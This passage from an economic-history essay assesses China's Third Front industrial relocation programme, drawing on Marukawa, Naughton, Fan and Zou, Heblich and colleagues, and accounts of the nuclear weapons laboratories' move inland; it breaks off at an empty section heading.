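Full capacity is also the wrong standard for judging a Chinese factory of this period. In 1972 Yang, then a reporter in the coastal city of Tianjin, worked a night shift at a petrol-engine plant with more than 80 machines. Between 11 and 14 of them ran during the day, and only two ran after two in the morning. A veteran worker told him that the plant made 3,500 engines a year and could make 20,000 with the same staff, if people had a reason to work and the equipment were somewhat better. State inspectors checked 8,373 products in the winter of 1971–72, and on average 45 per cent passed. Tianjin was a major industrial city with railways, a port and suppliers, so neither remoteness nor dispersal can explain the idle machines there. One workshop cannot represent the whole coast, and the Third Front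 figures come from the 1980s, when the incentives Yang found missing had begun to return. Still, the Tianjin evidence suggests that a good part of the idle capacity in the mountains came from a system in which neither managers nor workers gained by producing more.

The government's own verdict on the sites came in a survey in 1985, which covered a little over 2,000 enterprises and institutes. It sorted them into three groups:

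| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Construction succeeded and the unit was economically efficient | 48% |
| Construction basically succeeded, but various problems kept the unit from using its capacity and it was not very efficient | 45% |
| Serious problems with the site and no prospects | 7% |

People quote this survey both to defend the programme and to condemn it. It mixes two questions, whether a factory was in a bad place and whether it was doing good business, and only the last group is defined by location. The problems of the 45 per cent in the middle could have come from a bad location, a bad product or a lack of orders. The 48 per cent counted as successes is hard to reconcile with military plants that used less than a third of their equipment, unless the successes were mostly steelworks, power-equipment makers and other civilian units. Marukawa also notes that Chinese officials use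 "Third Front enterprise" loosely, for almost any heavy-industry firm in the region. Several of the region's best-known state firms, such as the car maker Chang'an and the television maker Changhong, date from before 1964 and stand on flat land near big cities. If the survey counted firms like these, it made the programme look better than it was.

### What the same money might have produced

Marukawa tried to estimate what Chinese industry would have gained if the state had spent its money elsewhere. He divided the rise in annual industrial output between 1965 and 1975 by the investment made from 1966 to 1975, which gives the extra yearly output per yuan invested.

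| Region | Heavy industry | Light industry |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven Third Front provinces | 0.445 yuan | 3.507 yuan |
| Rest of China | 1.179 yuan | 5.409 yuan |

The state put 68.8 billion yuan into heavy industry in the eleven provinces over the decade, and Marukawa treats this as roughly equal to the Third Front without its railways. He then imagines spreading that sum over the other three groups in proportion to their output in 1965. Their weighted average is 3.43 yuan for each yuan invested. The gain is 68.8 billion × (3.43 − 0.445), or 205.3 billion yuan a year by 1975. This would have made industrial output 64 per cent higher than it was. Put the other way round, the Third Front left output nearly 40 per cent below what it could have been. (The match with the 205.3 billion yuan that the state invested up to 1980 is a coincidence.)

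This is best read as an upper limit. The calculation assumes constant returns, so the tenth textile mill earns as much as the first. Weighting by 1965 output puts nearly three-fifths of the money, about 40 billion yuan, into light industry, but all of China invested only 14.6 billion in light industry during that decade. Farms would have needed a lot of investment of their own to supply cotton and other crops to factories expanding at several times the actual rate. Planned prices, which were high for consumer goods and low for ore and coal, also make light industry look more productive than it was.

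A more cautious version moves the money only to heavy industry in the rest of China. With Marukawa's own ratios, the gain is then 68.8 billion × (1.179 − 0.445), or about 50 billion yuan, some 16 per cent of industrial output in 1975. About a quarter of his estimate thus comes from the choice of where to build, and the rest from the choice of what to build. The 50 billion yuan figure is the relevant one for the cost of remoteness, dispersal and concealment.

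Even the smaller number has problems, some of which exaggerate the loss. Factories on the coast could raise output by using old equipment harder, but the method attributes all of that growth to new investment. It also counts steelworks and mines that opened after 1975 as a cost without any benefit. Other effects make the estimate too low. Coastal plants gave up engineers, skilled workers and machines to the interior, and many received no money to replace worn equipment. Imported technology also went mainly to the Third Front. The coast would therefore have done better without the programme than it did. Marukawa adds that the older railways, the cities and agriculture were all short of resources, and that transport later became a serious bottleneck for the economy.

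Naughton (1988) concluded that the programme's damage to China's development was "certainly more far-reaching than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution". Yearly output figures partly support this. Industrial output fell by 14 per cent in 1967 and another 5 per cent in 1968, then rose by 34 per cent in 1969. The direct loss from the Cultural Revolution's fighting was therefore short-lived, whereas badly sited Third Front factories kept losing money for decades.

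But the two kinds of damage are hard to separate. The fighting delayed Third Front projects, and army officers who owed their power to the Cultural Revolution drove the second wave of construction. Yang cites an estimate that China lost 500 billion yuan of national income over the decade. It is based on a fall in the income gained from each 100 yuan of accumulated funds, from 32 yuan under the First Five-Year Plan to 19.6 yuan in the Cultural Revolution years. Those funds include the Third Front's money, so adding this estimate to Marukawa's would count part of the loss twice.

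### Twenty years of moving out

Planners kept following the site rules after the emergency that had produced them was over. After 1972 China bought petrochemical plants from the West to make clothing fibre and fertiliser, and planners put some of these in hidden places too. One went into the hills outside Beijing, where its smoke collected in the valley and cut visibility even at midday. Marukawa sees no defence reason for the choice and thinks officials applied the old rule without considering whether it still made sense.

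In 1983 the State Council opened an office in Chengdu to reorganise the Third Front enterprises. The following August Premier Zhao Ziyang set the policy. Military plants would also make civilian goods, better-placed plants would get money to expand, and the state, provinces and enterprises would together spend two billion yuan on the reorganisation. That was about one per cent of what the programme had cost, so most plants had to stay where they were.

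The government moved or closed 118 enterprises and institutes in the Seventh Five-Year Plan (1986–90) and 115 in the Eighth (1991–95). It then added others to the list, and moves continued into the Tenth (2001–05). The 233 units in the first two rounds were more than one in nine of those in the 1985 survey. The survey had written off only 7 per cent, so either its criteria were too lenient or more plants failed once they had to cover their own costs. Marukawa counts about eight years of serious construction, more than seven further years before the state clearly ended the programme, and over twenty years to correct the worst sites.

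Relocation took so long partly because the state restricted where the plants could go. It preferred small and medium-sized towns near the old site, avoided large cities and ruled out a return to the coast. Many firms opened branch factories on the coast anyway, partly to give their staff something to do. In 1991 Jiang Zemin, the party leader, accepted these "windows" but told the firms not to abandon the interior. Some enterprises that had permission to move did nothing for five years. Marukawa blames this on a habit of waiting for the state. The workers felt that the state had sent them to the mountains and owed them a way out.

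In the early 1990s, when the government limited car production to eight bases, it gave two of the places to military firms in the region. Chang'an, in the city of Chongqing, formed a joint venture with Suzuki and did well with small cars. Guizhou Aviation Industry, a typical Third Front company at a remote site, made small cars with Fuji Heavy Industries and struggled. Guizhou Aviation owned an engine factory with 3,000 employees and no work. The two firms also had different partners and histories, so location was not the only difference between them, but being one of the eight bases did not rescue the remote firm.

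The Second Automobile Works fared better. Naughton writes that it made very few lorries while it was spread over the valleys around Shiyan, and that it eventually moved to Wuhan, which planners had originally rejected as too exposed. It then formed joint ventures with foreign car makers, starting with Peugeot. Naughton sees the move as part of a wider policy of relocating skilled groups together instead of leaving each worker to find a job, and thinks the policy worked well where people could adapt. The state could thus recover some of what it had spent on people and machines, but not what it had spent on roads, tunnels and workshops in places its factories later left.

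Many others stayed behind. In Guangyuan, a poor and mountainous part of northern Sichuan, most of the electronics and arms units moved to towns nearer Chengdu, but two centrally owned companies remained, which Marukawa takes to be Third Front firms. In 2001 they had debts equal to 138 per cent of their assets and lost 300 million yuan. In December 2002 Yang saw several hundred Third Front workers force their way into the Guizhou party headquarters compound. They wanted the province to deal with the problems the programme had left them.

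## Local gains and national losses in the long run

Idle machines and unfinished buildings are direct costs of the Third Front plants, but a large factory also affects the firms around it, sometimes long after its own products have stopped selling. A spillover is a benefit that a plant brings to other local firms without being paid for it. If an arms factory trains a machinist who later opens a workshop, the workshop gains a skill that the arms factory paid for. Agglomeration gains are the broader advantages of being near other firms, suppliers and skilled workers. Know-how spreads as people change jobs, employers draw on the same pool of trained workers, and parts makers find customers close by.

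Building a plant in the mountains instead of on the coast deprives the coastal city of any benefits the plant would have brought its neighbours, and gives the inland district a large employer where there may have been none. The district may not benefit overall, because a dominant state factory can also take the best workers and leave little room for new firms.

### How the site rules made a natural experiment

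Spillovers are hard to measure because governments usually put factories where they expect growth, so a place that is rich thirty years later might have become rich without the factory. Fan and Zou addressed this problem by using the military rules for choosing sites. Planners wanted hills for protection and a railway, existing or under construction, so that they could start quickly. If two places were equally rugged and equally far from a railway, and only one received a large factory, the reason probably had little to do with how well private business would do there decades later.

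Fan and Zou checked this against conditions before the programme. Inside the Third Front, places with a larger urban population in 1964 received more investment, but most of this link disappeared once they controlled for terrain and distance from a railway. In the rest of China, the link remained and was about three times as strong as in the Third Front.

Fan and Zou's unit of analysis is the prefecture, the level of government between the province and the county. A typical prefecture covered about 25,000 square kilometres and had about four million people in 2000. Of the region's 89 prefectures, they excluded seven major cities, Chongqing and six provincial capitals, because such cities enjoy special privileges. They also excluded nine where more than 15 per cent of people were urban in 1964, since the programme mainly targeted places far from existing industry. That left 73 prefectures.

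The measure for each prefecture is the number of workers in large and medium-sized manufacturing plants in the 1985 industrial census, as a percentage of all workers. The average was 1.1 per cent, and half the prefectures had less than 0.54 per cent. Because this measures jobs in 1985 rather than money spent, a prefecture where the state had spent heavily on a steelworks that never opened would appear to have received almost nothing. The results therefore describe the effect of plants that began operating, and they cannot give the return on the 205 billion yuan that the state invested.

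The census list also omits weapons plants that the military ran directly, and it includes plants older than the programme. Fan and Zou's counts imply that these older plants made up roughly two in five of the region's large plants outside the provincial capitals. Fan and Zou found similar results when they used only plants that opened during the programme.

### More private firms, twenty years later

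Fan and Zou studied private manufacturing in 2004, about twenty years after China began letting private firms compete with state firms. They counted a firm as private only if no level of government owned any part of it.

Fan and Zou estimated the effect in two ways. The first compares prefectures within the same province, holding constant terrain, distance from the 1962 railway network and conditions before the programme, such as population density. The second uses the timing of railway construction. Planners were in a hurry, so they put plants along lines that existed or were under construction in 1962, and the programme had lost momentum by the time later lines opened. Two prefectures could therefore have equally good rail access in 1980 even though only the one with the earlier line had received factories. Fan and Zou used distance from the 1962 network as an instrument, which means they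 used it to predict each prefecture's large-plant employment, holding constant distance from the 1980 network, and then related only the predicted part to private employment in 2004.

The table gives the effect of one extra percentage point of workers in large plants in 1985.

| Private manufacturing in 2004 | Average prefecture | Effect, similar prefectures compared | Effect, railway timing |
|---|---|---|---|
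| Share of all workers | 2.7% | +1.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Share of all workers, firms founded 1985–98 only | 0.9% | +0.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Firms per 10,000 workers | 3.8 | +1.1 | +1.6 |

An extra percentage point of large-plant employment raised private manufacturing employment by 60 to 80 per cent of its average level. But the benefit took two decades to appear, so it would matter little in a race lasting a few years.

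A weakness of the railway method is that a prefecture with a line in 1962 had up to 18 more years of rail service than one that got its line in 1980, which could have helped private firms even without a factory. Fan and Zou show that the early lines were not concentrated in places that were already more urban or densely populated, but the extra years of service could still have had an effect. The first method avoids this problem by comparing prefectures at the same distance from the early network. It also gives the lower figure, so 1.6 points is the safer estimate, although the difference between the two is within the margin of statistical error.

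Old state factories that had passed to private owners by 2004 do not seem to explain the effect. Fan and Zou's strict definition of a private firm excludes many of these factories. The effect also appears among firms founded between 1985 and 1998, before the main wave of privatisation, and among firms with no more than 25 workers. Nearly all the large state plants had more than 200 workers in 1985, so few of these small firms can be former state plants. Continuing subsidies do not seem to explain the effect either, since it did not shrink when Fan and Zou allowed for the later growth of state industry.

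Planners first chose Xiangxi in western Hunan for the Second Automobile Works, but the factory went to Shiyan after the search team decided that Xiangxi's valleys were not steep enough. In 1985 large plants employed 5.1 per cent of workers in Shiyan and 0.1 per cent in Xiangxi. By 2004 private manufacturers employed 5.6 per cent of workers in Shiyan and 2.0 per cent in Xiangxi. Fan and Zou also compared Shiyan with a weighted mix of prefectures that had resembled it before the programme but received no big plants. Private manufacturers employed 1.4 per cent of workers in that mix. This is close to the share in Xiangxi, which suggests that the planners knew nothing about a site's prospects that Fan and Zou's data missed.

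Shiyan also gained less than the main estimates predict. It had about five points more large-plant employment than either comparison and about four points more private employment. That is 0.7 to 0.9 points of private employment for each point of large-plant employment, roughly half the safer estimate. One case cannot show why, but extra plants may bring diminishing gains, or a town that depends on one lorry maker may produce fewer new businesses than a town with several industries.

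The evidence on productivity is weaker. With each extra point of large-plant employment, the total factor productivity of private firms (their output per combined unit of labour and capital) was about 10 per cent higher, and manufacturing wages were about 3 per cent higher. If there were no real effect, estimates this large would still appear by chance a little less than one time in ten, and many economists require less than one in twenty. The productivity data also exclude private firms with annual sales below five million yuan.

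Most of the new factory workers seem to have been local. Prefectures with more large plants attracted no more migrants from elsewhere, but a larger share of their rural-registered residents worked in manufacturing. About a fifth of the extra private employment was in the same industry as the original plants, compared with the twentieth expected from an even spread over the 19 industries in the data, so skills and suppliers specific to an industry probably mattered. Heavy and light industry led to similar total gains. The planners' preference for heavy industry therefore does not seem to have reduced spillovers in the region, although Marukawa's estimates suggest that it greatly reduced the country's direct output.

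### Why the country probably lost

A prefecture with a plant can do better than one without, even if the same plant would have done more good in Wuhan or Tianjin. Fan and Zou could not observe how the plants would have done elsewhere, so they used a simple model to work out the conditions under which the programme would raise national output, and then checked whether those conditions held.

The model moves one state factory from a prefecture outside the Third Front to one inside it with the same population. The factory earns less there because productivity is lower. It also draws farmers into industry, and each of them adds the difference between what a worker produces in a factory and on the land. Measured by monthly wages in 2005, that difference was 453 yuan in the Third Front and 563 yuan elsewhere. The factory also raises local wages, but a 3 per cent rise is worth more where wages are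 higher and more people work in industry. On each count the gain is larger in the richer prefecture, unless a factory in a poor place draws many more people into industry or has a much stronger effect on wages.

Some theories of development hold that poor places can be caught in a poverty trap, where people are too poor to save and too inexperienced to start firms, so one big investment could set off growth that would not otherwise begin. Fan and Zou tested this by splitting the 73 prefectures in half by how urban they were in 1964. Each extra point of large-plant employment went with 1.58 points more private manufacturing employment in the less urban half and 1.68 points more in the more urban half, a difference well within the margin of error. The effects on wages were also nearly identical, and very large investments brought no more per worker than small ones.

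Firms in the Third Front were about 15 to 30 per cent less productive than firms elsewhere, so moving plants there probably lowered China's total output. This comparison does not establish how large the loss was, because Fan and Zou do not estimate the spillovers that the same plants would have produced elsewhere.

The conclusion that the Third Front caused a national loss depends on some assumptions. Spillovers were similar in the less and more urban halves of the sample, but those halves averaged only 5 and 9 per cent urban in 1964, so this is weak evidence about cities like Shanghai, where another factory might have brought mostly congestion. Fan and Zou checked for this by comparing prefectures across China in 2004, and found no fall in productivity in those with the most manufacturing workers per square kilometre. The wage and productivity gaps also date from 2004 and 2005, after 25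 years of reforms that favoured the coast, so they may have been smaller in the 1960s. But Marukawa's output figures for 1966–75 show much lower returns on investment in the Third Front provinces, so a national loss is likely even if the gaps were smaller then.

All these estimates come from the December 2017 version of the study, and those in the final article may differ in detail. Fan and Zou reach the same conclusions in that article, published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2021. They attribute the local gains to new private firms, find no stronger agglomeration in poorer places and conclude that the programme "likely hurt the aggregate efficiency" of the economy. They also find that the programme reduced regional inequality, which a government might value even at some loss of output.

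### Soviet-aided plants and a lead that disappeared

China had chosen factory sites with bombers in mind before the Third Front. *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) studies 149 plants that China built with Soviet help in the 1950s. The Soviet Union supplied more than half of the equipment and sent 20,000 experts. Planners first looked in provinces with little industry for places with good transport and nearby coal or ore. Senior officers then helped choose sites that American and Taiwanese bombers would find hard to reach. At the time, China counted Soviet and North Korean airbases as protection, so a belt from the north-east to Gansu seemed fairly safe. After the alliance broke up in 1960, the Soviet bases became a threat, and planners had to look deeper inland.

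Heblich and colleagues matched the 98 counties that had such a plant, or were within 25 kilometres of one, with 98 others about equally well suited to industry. Their instrument was how hard each county was to reach by air from enemy bases in 1953, and they controlled for the same measure in 1964 to avoid picking up the effect of later military siting. Output per head in the counties with or near plants was about 80 per cent higher than in the matched counties in 1982, but about 20 per cent lower by 2010. Over the same period, the share of workers in industry went from 22 percentage points higher to 6 points lower.

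The result for 2010 depends on the instrument. In a simple comparison with the same control variables, the counties with plants were about 34 per cent ahead in 1982 and 10 per cent ahead in 2010, but the 2010 lead is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both methods show the counties losing most or all of their early lead, but only the instrument shows them falling behind. The instrument, safety from air attack in 1953, also favours the north, which later declined, over the south-east, which boomed. Heblich and colleagues tested for this by dropping southern and coastal areas and by allowing for the decline of state firms, and the pattern held.

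The Soviet-aided plants mostly did well. Nine closed, all of them mines, and most of the others remained leaders in their industries. But between 1998 and 2007, other firms nearby were around 25 per cent less productive than similar firms in the matched counties. They also applied for fewer patents and were more likely to charge prices far above their costs.

Heblich and colleagues blame specialisation. Suppliers and customers of the big plant accounted for almost 10 per cent of local output, against about 6 per cent for the same kinds of firm in the matched counties. They seem to have made comfortable profits from the plant and had little reason to innovate. Outside this group, production was scattered among small clusters. Potential founders of new firms were also scarce. In 2015 college graduates in these counties were less likely to be managers, and more of the graduates registered there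 had moved to another province.

| | Fan and Zou | Heblich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Large plants in the Third Front region | 149 plants built with Soviet aid in the 1950s |
| Places | 73 inland prefectures | 98 counties with a plant, 98 without |
| Comparison | Other poor inland prefectures | Counties about equally suited to industry |
| Outcome | Private manufacturing in 2004 | Output per head in 1982 and 2010 |
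| Finding | More private jobs, probably higher productivity | 80% ahead in 1982, 20% behind in 2010 |

Both findings can hold, mainly because the comparison places were so different. Fan and Zou compared places that received a large plant with poor, mountainous places that mostly had very little industry. Heblich and colleagues compared them with counties that had good transport and resources and could industrialise without a big state plant, as many did. Industry's share of employment in these matched counties rose from 25 per cent in 1982 to 32 per cent in 2010, while in the counties with plants it fell from 33 to 28 per cent. A big plant can therefore be much better for a place than having no industry, but worse in the long run than a mixture of smaller firms.

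The plants' ages may also matter. The Soviet-aided plants were roughly ten to fifteen years older than most Third Front plants, so the Third Front prefectures may have lost some of their lead after 2004. Timing alone cannot explain the difference in findings, because Heblich and colleagues found low productivity from 1998 to 2007, a period that includes the year of Fan and Zou's data. Heblich and colleagues also studied counties, which are much smaller than prefectures. A new firm two counties away from a big plant, but in the same prefecture, would count as a gain in Fan and Zou's data but not in the county data.

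The Third Front plants may also have done less harm to local business because they were weaker. An arms factory with no orders has few suppliers that could become complacent, and its skilled workers have good reason to leave and start something else. Heblich and colleagues found that counties whose plant had closed or received less money did, if anything, slightly better in the long run, which fits this idea. Neither study tests this explanation for the Third Front.

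### The inland firms that did well

Marukawa's study of individual firms gives a less favourable picture than Fan and Zou's averages. The region's livelier state firms, including Chang'an and Changhong, are older than the programme and close to big cities, as is the motorcycle maker Jialing. Chang'an grew out of an arsenal that moved inland during the war with Japan. Marukawa credits Jialing and other state firms with supplying the technology for Chongqing's many private start-ups. This is a good example of a spillover, but it happened in a big city around older firms, where one would expect agglomeration gains to be strongest. Fan and Zou excluded Chongqing, so their results do not depend on this case.

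The results were very different in Guangyuan, in northern Sichuan, where the programme put arms plants and 15 electronics units, some of them making radar. Marukawa calls the Third Front firms enclaves that did little for the local economy. By the early 2000s the city government had given up on them and was trying to attract private companies from the coastal province of Zhejiang. A drinks company built a factory to make green tea for the western market. A canning company paid local farmers to grow fruit for juice, whereas a radar plant has no reason to buy from local farms. Traders opened hundreds of stalls selling clothes and household goods, because the city is well placed to supply both the south-west and the north-west.

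Guangyuan is only one city, so evidence from it does not disprove an average over 73 prefectures. Both findings could also be true if ordinary machinery plants passed on skills and secret weapons plants did not. Fan and Zou's plant list leaves out the weapons plants that the military ran directly, so their estimate may be too high for the most military part of the programme.

Some small plants did better than the large ones. In Yibin, in southern Sichuan, the 506 employees of a Small Third Front detonator factory bought it from the county government in 1995. The factory then paid dividends of about 18 per cent a year, and by 1999 its workers' incomes were 2.6 times their level before the sale. In 1996, the workers at an electric-motor factory, hidden among hills but close to the town, bought it too. That factory had about twice as many employees as it needed and barely avoided a loss. Both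 firms had less advanced equipment and fewer skilled people than the centrally run plants, but they also had less to support. Marukawa thinks the larger firms' habit of waiting for help from the state did even more damage than their bad locations.

Some of the programme's benefits also left the region. According to Naughton, 20,000 workers from the army's engineering corps moved to the new Shenzhen economic zone between 1979 and 1982, and several managers from the Second Automobile Works rose to senior posts in government and industry. A study of inland prefectures cannot measure these gains. But many of the skilled people had come from coastal or north-eastern plants, so their later success is a benefit of the Third Front only to the extent that they learned things there that they would not have learned at home.

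Meyskens offers the strongest defence of the Third Front's legacy, based on ten years of archival research and about 120 interviews. In Lüthi's summary, the investments in the interior were "not a complete waste". Meyskens estimates that about half of the projects were economically viable and that the rest were failures or military projects that are now obsolete. Local people also gained railways, power, industry and clean water. Lüthi notes that in 1960 tens of millions of people in provinces such as Gansu and Qinghai still had no electricity. Meyskens's estimate is close to the 48 per cent that the government's 1985 survey counted as successes. If the estimate rests on that survey, it may also include firms older than the programme.

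Naughton emphasises how much of the effort was wasted, and thinks that public discussion in China avoids the subject. He and Meyskens disagree less about the facts than about the standard for judging the programme. Fan and Zou's results support Meyskens's view that the region gained something lasting, and Naughton's view that the country could have used the money better. The programme took nearly 40 per cent of the national construction budget, so "not a complete waste" is a low standard to judge it by.

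The railways are the best part of Meyskens's case, but Fan and Zou's estimates leave out their effect because both methods hold rail access constant. The programme's local gain could therefore be larger than they found. Naughton has doubts even about the railways. The modern line from Chengdu to Kunming bypasses Panzhihua, although connecting the steelworks there was one of the main reasons for building the original line.

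## Laboratories, electronics and universities moved inland

The Third Front included research institutes as well as factories, and laboratories can lose time that output figures do not record. No historian appears to have estimated how much research time laboratories lost by moving inland. Only case histories exist, and the fullest covers the laboratory that designed China's nuclear weapons. Because the dates of its tests are known, it is possible to look for delays.

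### The weapons laboratory before 1969

The weapons programme was already working at several sites when its research was fastest. Its theorists were in Beijing. It ran explosives experiments and made bombs at Base 221, a secret complex on the high plateau of Qinghai province, and tested them at Lop Nur in Xinjiang. The programme's administration moved from Beijing to Qinghai in March 1965 but kept a branch in Beijing, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024). Later that year the physicist Yu Min took a group to Shanghai to use a computer there, and in about a hundred days they found the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

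China tested that principle on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb. The other four early nuclear powers all took longer, and the ministry in charge had aimed for 1968. Research spread over distant sites could therefore progress very quickly, at least when each group was near its equipment or could travel to it.

The move to Qinghai had also followed a sensible order. An official Chinese history, partly translated by the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service as *Selections from 'China Today: Nuclear Industry'* (1988), describes the base as unfinished at the end of 1962. The Soviet Union had stopped sending technical data, so the builders had no designs for some of the laboratories. Food was so short that the base put 1,500 people to work farming, herding and fishing. Meanwhile the scientists did much of their work around Beijing, using a borrowed army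 firing range and another institute's instruments. They began moving to Qinghai in 1963, once there was somewhere for them to work.

### A month without a computer

China's nuclear weapons theory institute moved to Sichuan before its new site was ready. *周光召与中国核武器科技事业* (Wu, Wang and He, 2025), a tribute to Zhou Guangzhao, one of the institute's leaders, describes its move from Beijing in November 1969 to Caojiagou, a valley in Zitong county in the north of the province. The institute's calculations depended on a large vacuum-tube computer, built by the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the hydrogen bomb, that could not be moved. The scientists were left with nothing to do while the armed forces waited for several weapon designs. The site had no staff housing, so one of its two office buildings became a dormitory, where men and women lived separately and small children stayed with their mothers.

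After a month Zhou Guangzhao told the staff to go back and use the computers in Beijing. They returned in batches, officially on business trips, and finished the designs on schedule. But other organisations had taken over their offices, library and homes. They had also lost their Beijing household registration, which gave families access to basic supplies, schools and nurseries. Many leading researchers left, partly for this reason. The mathematician Zhou Yulin said the people who left could have staffed a second institute.

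The dispute over the move lasted much longer than the fear of war. From January to May 1975 the ministry ran a study class to make the institute's leaders commit to returning to Sichuan. Zhou Guangzhao refused and argued that the institute should concentrate on catching up with the most advanced countries. In spring 1978 his superiors transferred him to another post because the move had dragged on. In October 1984 the staff in Beijing were still registered in Zitong and formally on business trips.

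On this account, research stopped for about a month, but the disruption to people's lives lasted some fifteen years. The tribute comes from the institute's successor, so its claim that the designs were on time may be generous. The stoppage was short only because Zhou Guangzhao undid the move. If the staff had stayed in the valley, the designs would have had to wait until Sichuan had a suitable computer.

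Before the institute left Beijing, Zhou Guangzhao had the staff hurriedly write up their research and deposit it in the state archives, so that a sudden war would not destroy the technical records. This was cheaper than moving the institute, but it would not have protected the people or the computer.

### Purges, politics and test dates

The move coincided with a purge that probably did more damage. According to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026), persecution between 1969 and 1971 reached about 80 per cent of managers at the weapons research and manufacturing sites and about 90 per cent of their senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Wu Jilin, who directed the base, died, as did many of the programme's most capable experts. According to the official history, research returned to normal only gradually after the spring of 1973. That history blames Lin Biao's followers and omits the move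 to Sichuan from its account of weapons research in these years.

The table sets the main dates in weapons research beside the moves and the politics.

| Date | Weapons research | Moves and disruption |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | Test of the hydrogen-bomb principle | The Cultural Revolution is in its first year |
| September 1969 | First underground test | Theorists leave for Sichuan two months later |
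| 1970–74 | No underground tests | Purge until 1971, slow recovery from 1973 |
| 1975 and 1976 | Two underground tests | Ministry presses the theorists to leave Beijing again |
| 1977 | Neutron-bomb research begins | Zhou Guangzhao loses his post the next year |
| December 1984 | Test of the neutron-bomb principle | Theorists in Beijing still have their registration in Zitong |
| September 1988 | Successful neutron-bomb test | Follows a 30-month halt in testing |

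The gap of about six years between the first and second underground tests is the closest thing to a measured delay. It covers the move but also the entire purge, and China continued to test bombs in the atmosphere. The official history attributes the halt in underground testing to Lin Biao's followers.

One type of warhead also came several years late, for a reason unrelated to location. Parts made from a new material broke down in storage, as Yu Daguang, an electronics specialist who worked on the programme, recalls in *我国核武器工程的开创* (Yu, 2009). Yu thinks the first generation of weapons was developed quickly and economically overall, in about 28 years and with a little over twenty tests. The article does not blame the move for any delay, but this is weak evidence that the move caused none, since Yu deliberately left out the building of workshops and test sites.

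The neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, took China eleven years from the start of research to a successful test. The hydrogen bomb took less time. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray 2015) gives reasons for the slow pace other than the move inland: money was short, some scientists thought the weapon unnecessary, and the team combined the work with research on smaller warheads. The halt in testing from 1985 coincided with a Soviet moratorium and with a change of leadership that sidelined the weapon's main supporter.

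A reactor project at Jiajiang in Sichuan shows more clearly how much politics mattered. Builders broke ground there in September 1965 on a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. Two years later they had finished only the earthworks for the main building and none of the 14 main laboratories, a delay the official history attributes to the Cultural Revolution. In 1968 the leadership put a single headquarters in charge and sent in troops. Crews completed the reactor in April 1970, ahead of schedule, and operators began raising its power that July. The site was as remote in 1970 as in 1967, so the early delay was mostly political.

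### From Zitong to Mianyang

The rest of the weapons academy did settle in the mountains. The *Chongqing Daily* reports that the academy's headquarters moved from Qinghai to the foot of a mountain in Zitong, in keeping with the rule on mountains, concealment and caves. From there the academy directed 22 of the 45 nuclear tests that the newspaper counts. Deng Jiaxian, who had led the design of China's first atomic bomb, spent 14 years at the site.

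American intelligence followed the construction from photographs. The complex seemed complete by early 1971, and parts of it may have been usable from 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Mianyang / Zitong*. The new plants supplemented the older ones, which probably shortened any interruption, though none of these accounts records how long the experimental departments stopped work. Builders placed the workshops along narrow valleys and tried to disturb the hills and fields as little as possible. Analysts still identified the complex, partly from its dispersed layout and partly from its explosives test points, which resembled those in Qinghai.

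In the early 1990s, about two decades after the Zitong complex was finished, the academy moved again, to a new "science city" at Mianyang. The *Chongqing Daily* does not explain why, but Mianyang had advantages that a mountain valley lacked. It was on a main railway and a national highway, and more than 40 defence plants and research institutes had started in the area or moved to it during the Third Front years (Chen, 2011, *Mianyang*). They included a national aerodynamics centre with the largest wind tunnels in Asia. Some of the radar and electronics units that left the hills of Guangyuan also went to Mianyang. By 2008 the city was one of China's leading centres for civilian and military research (Cheung, 2008, *Mianyang-Science at the Epicenter*).

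The academy stayed in Sichuan but moved from scattered valleys to a city where its institutes were close together. Its theorists never settled there, and their institute is still in Beijing.

### Electronics and aircraft in Guizhou

The ministry that ran the electronics industry set out to build a complete military electronics complex in Guizhou, code-named 083. It controlled almost all of China's electronics expertise, and the project drew on that very small pool of specialists. Naughton says the project ran into "immense obstacles" but gives no dates for its products. Liu Honghai, writing in the early 1990s in *论我国三线企业的根本性改造*, reports that plants at Duyun and Kaili in Guizhou were developing equipment for satellite communications and broadcasting in the 1980s. The low use of the base's equipment in 1983 does not show how quickly its engineers could design something new.

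Some of the Guizhou firms opened offices in Shenzhen as soon as China created the special economic zone there, next to Hong Kong. The base later reorganised, moved many of its firms to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital, and took the name Zhenhua. It also transferred substantial operations to Shenzhen, and Naughton dates the city's rise as an electronics centre from this transfer. In 1989 the ministry's electronics firms became the China Electronics Corporation, which took control of Zhenhua in 2010 and moved its own operational headquarters to Shenzhen in 2021. Zhenhua still has its head office in Guiyang, and its main task is still to supply electronics for the armed forces and the space programme.

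Naughton thinks some of these moves were meant to produce better military firms, which could import foreign technology much more easily in Shenzhen than in Guizhou. If he is right, the base left the mountains partly to speed up its technical work and partly because it was losing money.

There is less evidence on Guizhou's aircraft industry. Marukawa covers the province's main aircraft company only from the 1990s, when it had turned to making small cars. The account gives no dates for aircraft designs or first flights, so it cannot show whether the mountain sites slowed development.

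### University branches

In a 1964 report, Li Fuchun called for leading universities to move inland. Tsinghua University opened a branch at Mianyang, and Peking University opened one at Hanzhong in southern Shaanxi. Both branches took in departments useful to defence, such as radio electronics, in about 1969, and their staff had been sent back to Beijing by about 1979.

These departments therefore spent roughly ten years inland, but the length of their stay doesn't show how much research was lost. The Cultural Revolution had stopped normal university admissions in 1966, and entrance examinations did not return until 1977, so teaching in Beijing suffered as well. A fair estimate would compare the departments that moved with similar ones that stayed, but no such comparison seems to exist.

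### The best people and machines

A slogan of the time told factories and institutes to "Send Excellent Personnel and Excellent Equipments to the Third Front", in Chen's translation. Managers seem to have done so, at least for the most important projects. Naughton uses the Second Automobile Works as his example and concludes that the programme cost more than the number of people and the price of the machinery suggest. If a factory gave up a tenth of its workers, and they were the ones who trained the others and set up the machines, it could lose much more than a tenth of its ability to solve problems.

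This selection also limits what we can conclude from the successes. The theorists who met their deadlines after the month in Caojiagou were among the ablest physicists in China. Zhou Guangzhao attributed the bomb programme's speed partly to the transfer of scientists who had already done excellent basic research. According to Zhao, the programme also received more than half of China's defence research and development budget between 1965 and 1979. An ordinary institute would probably have coped less well with the same move.

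### Isolation from new technology

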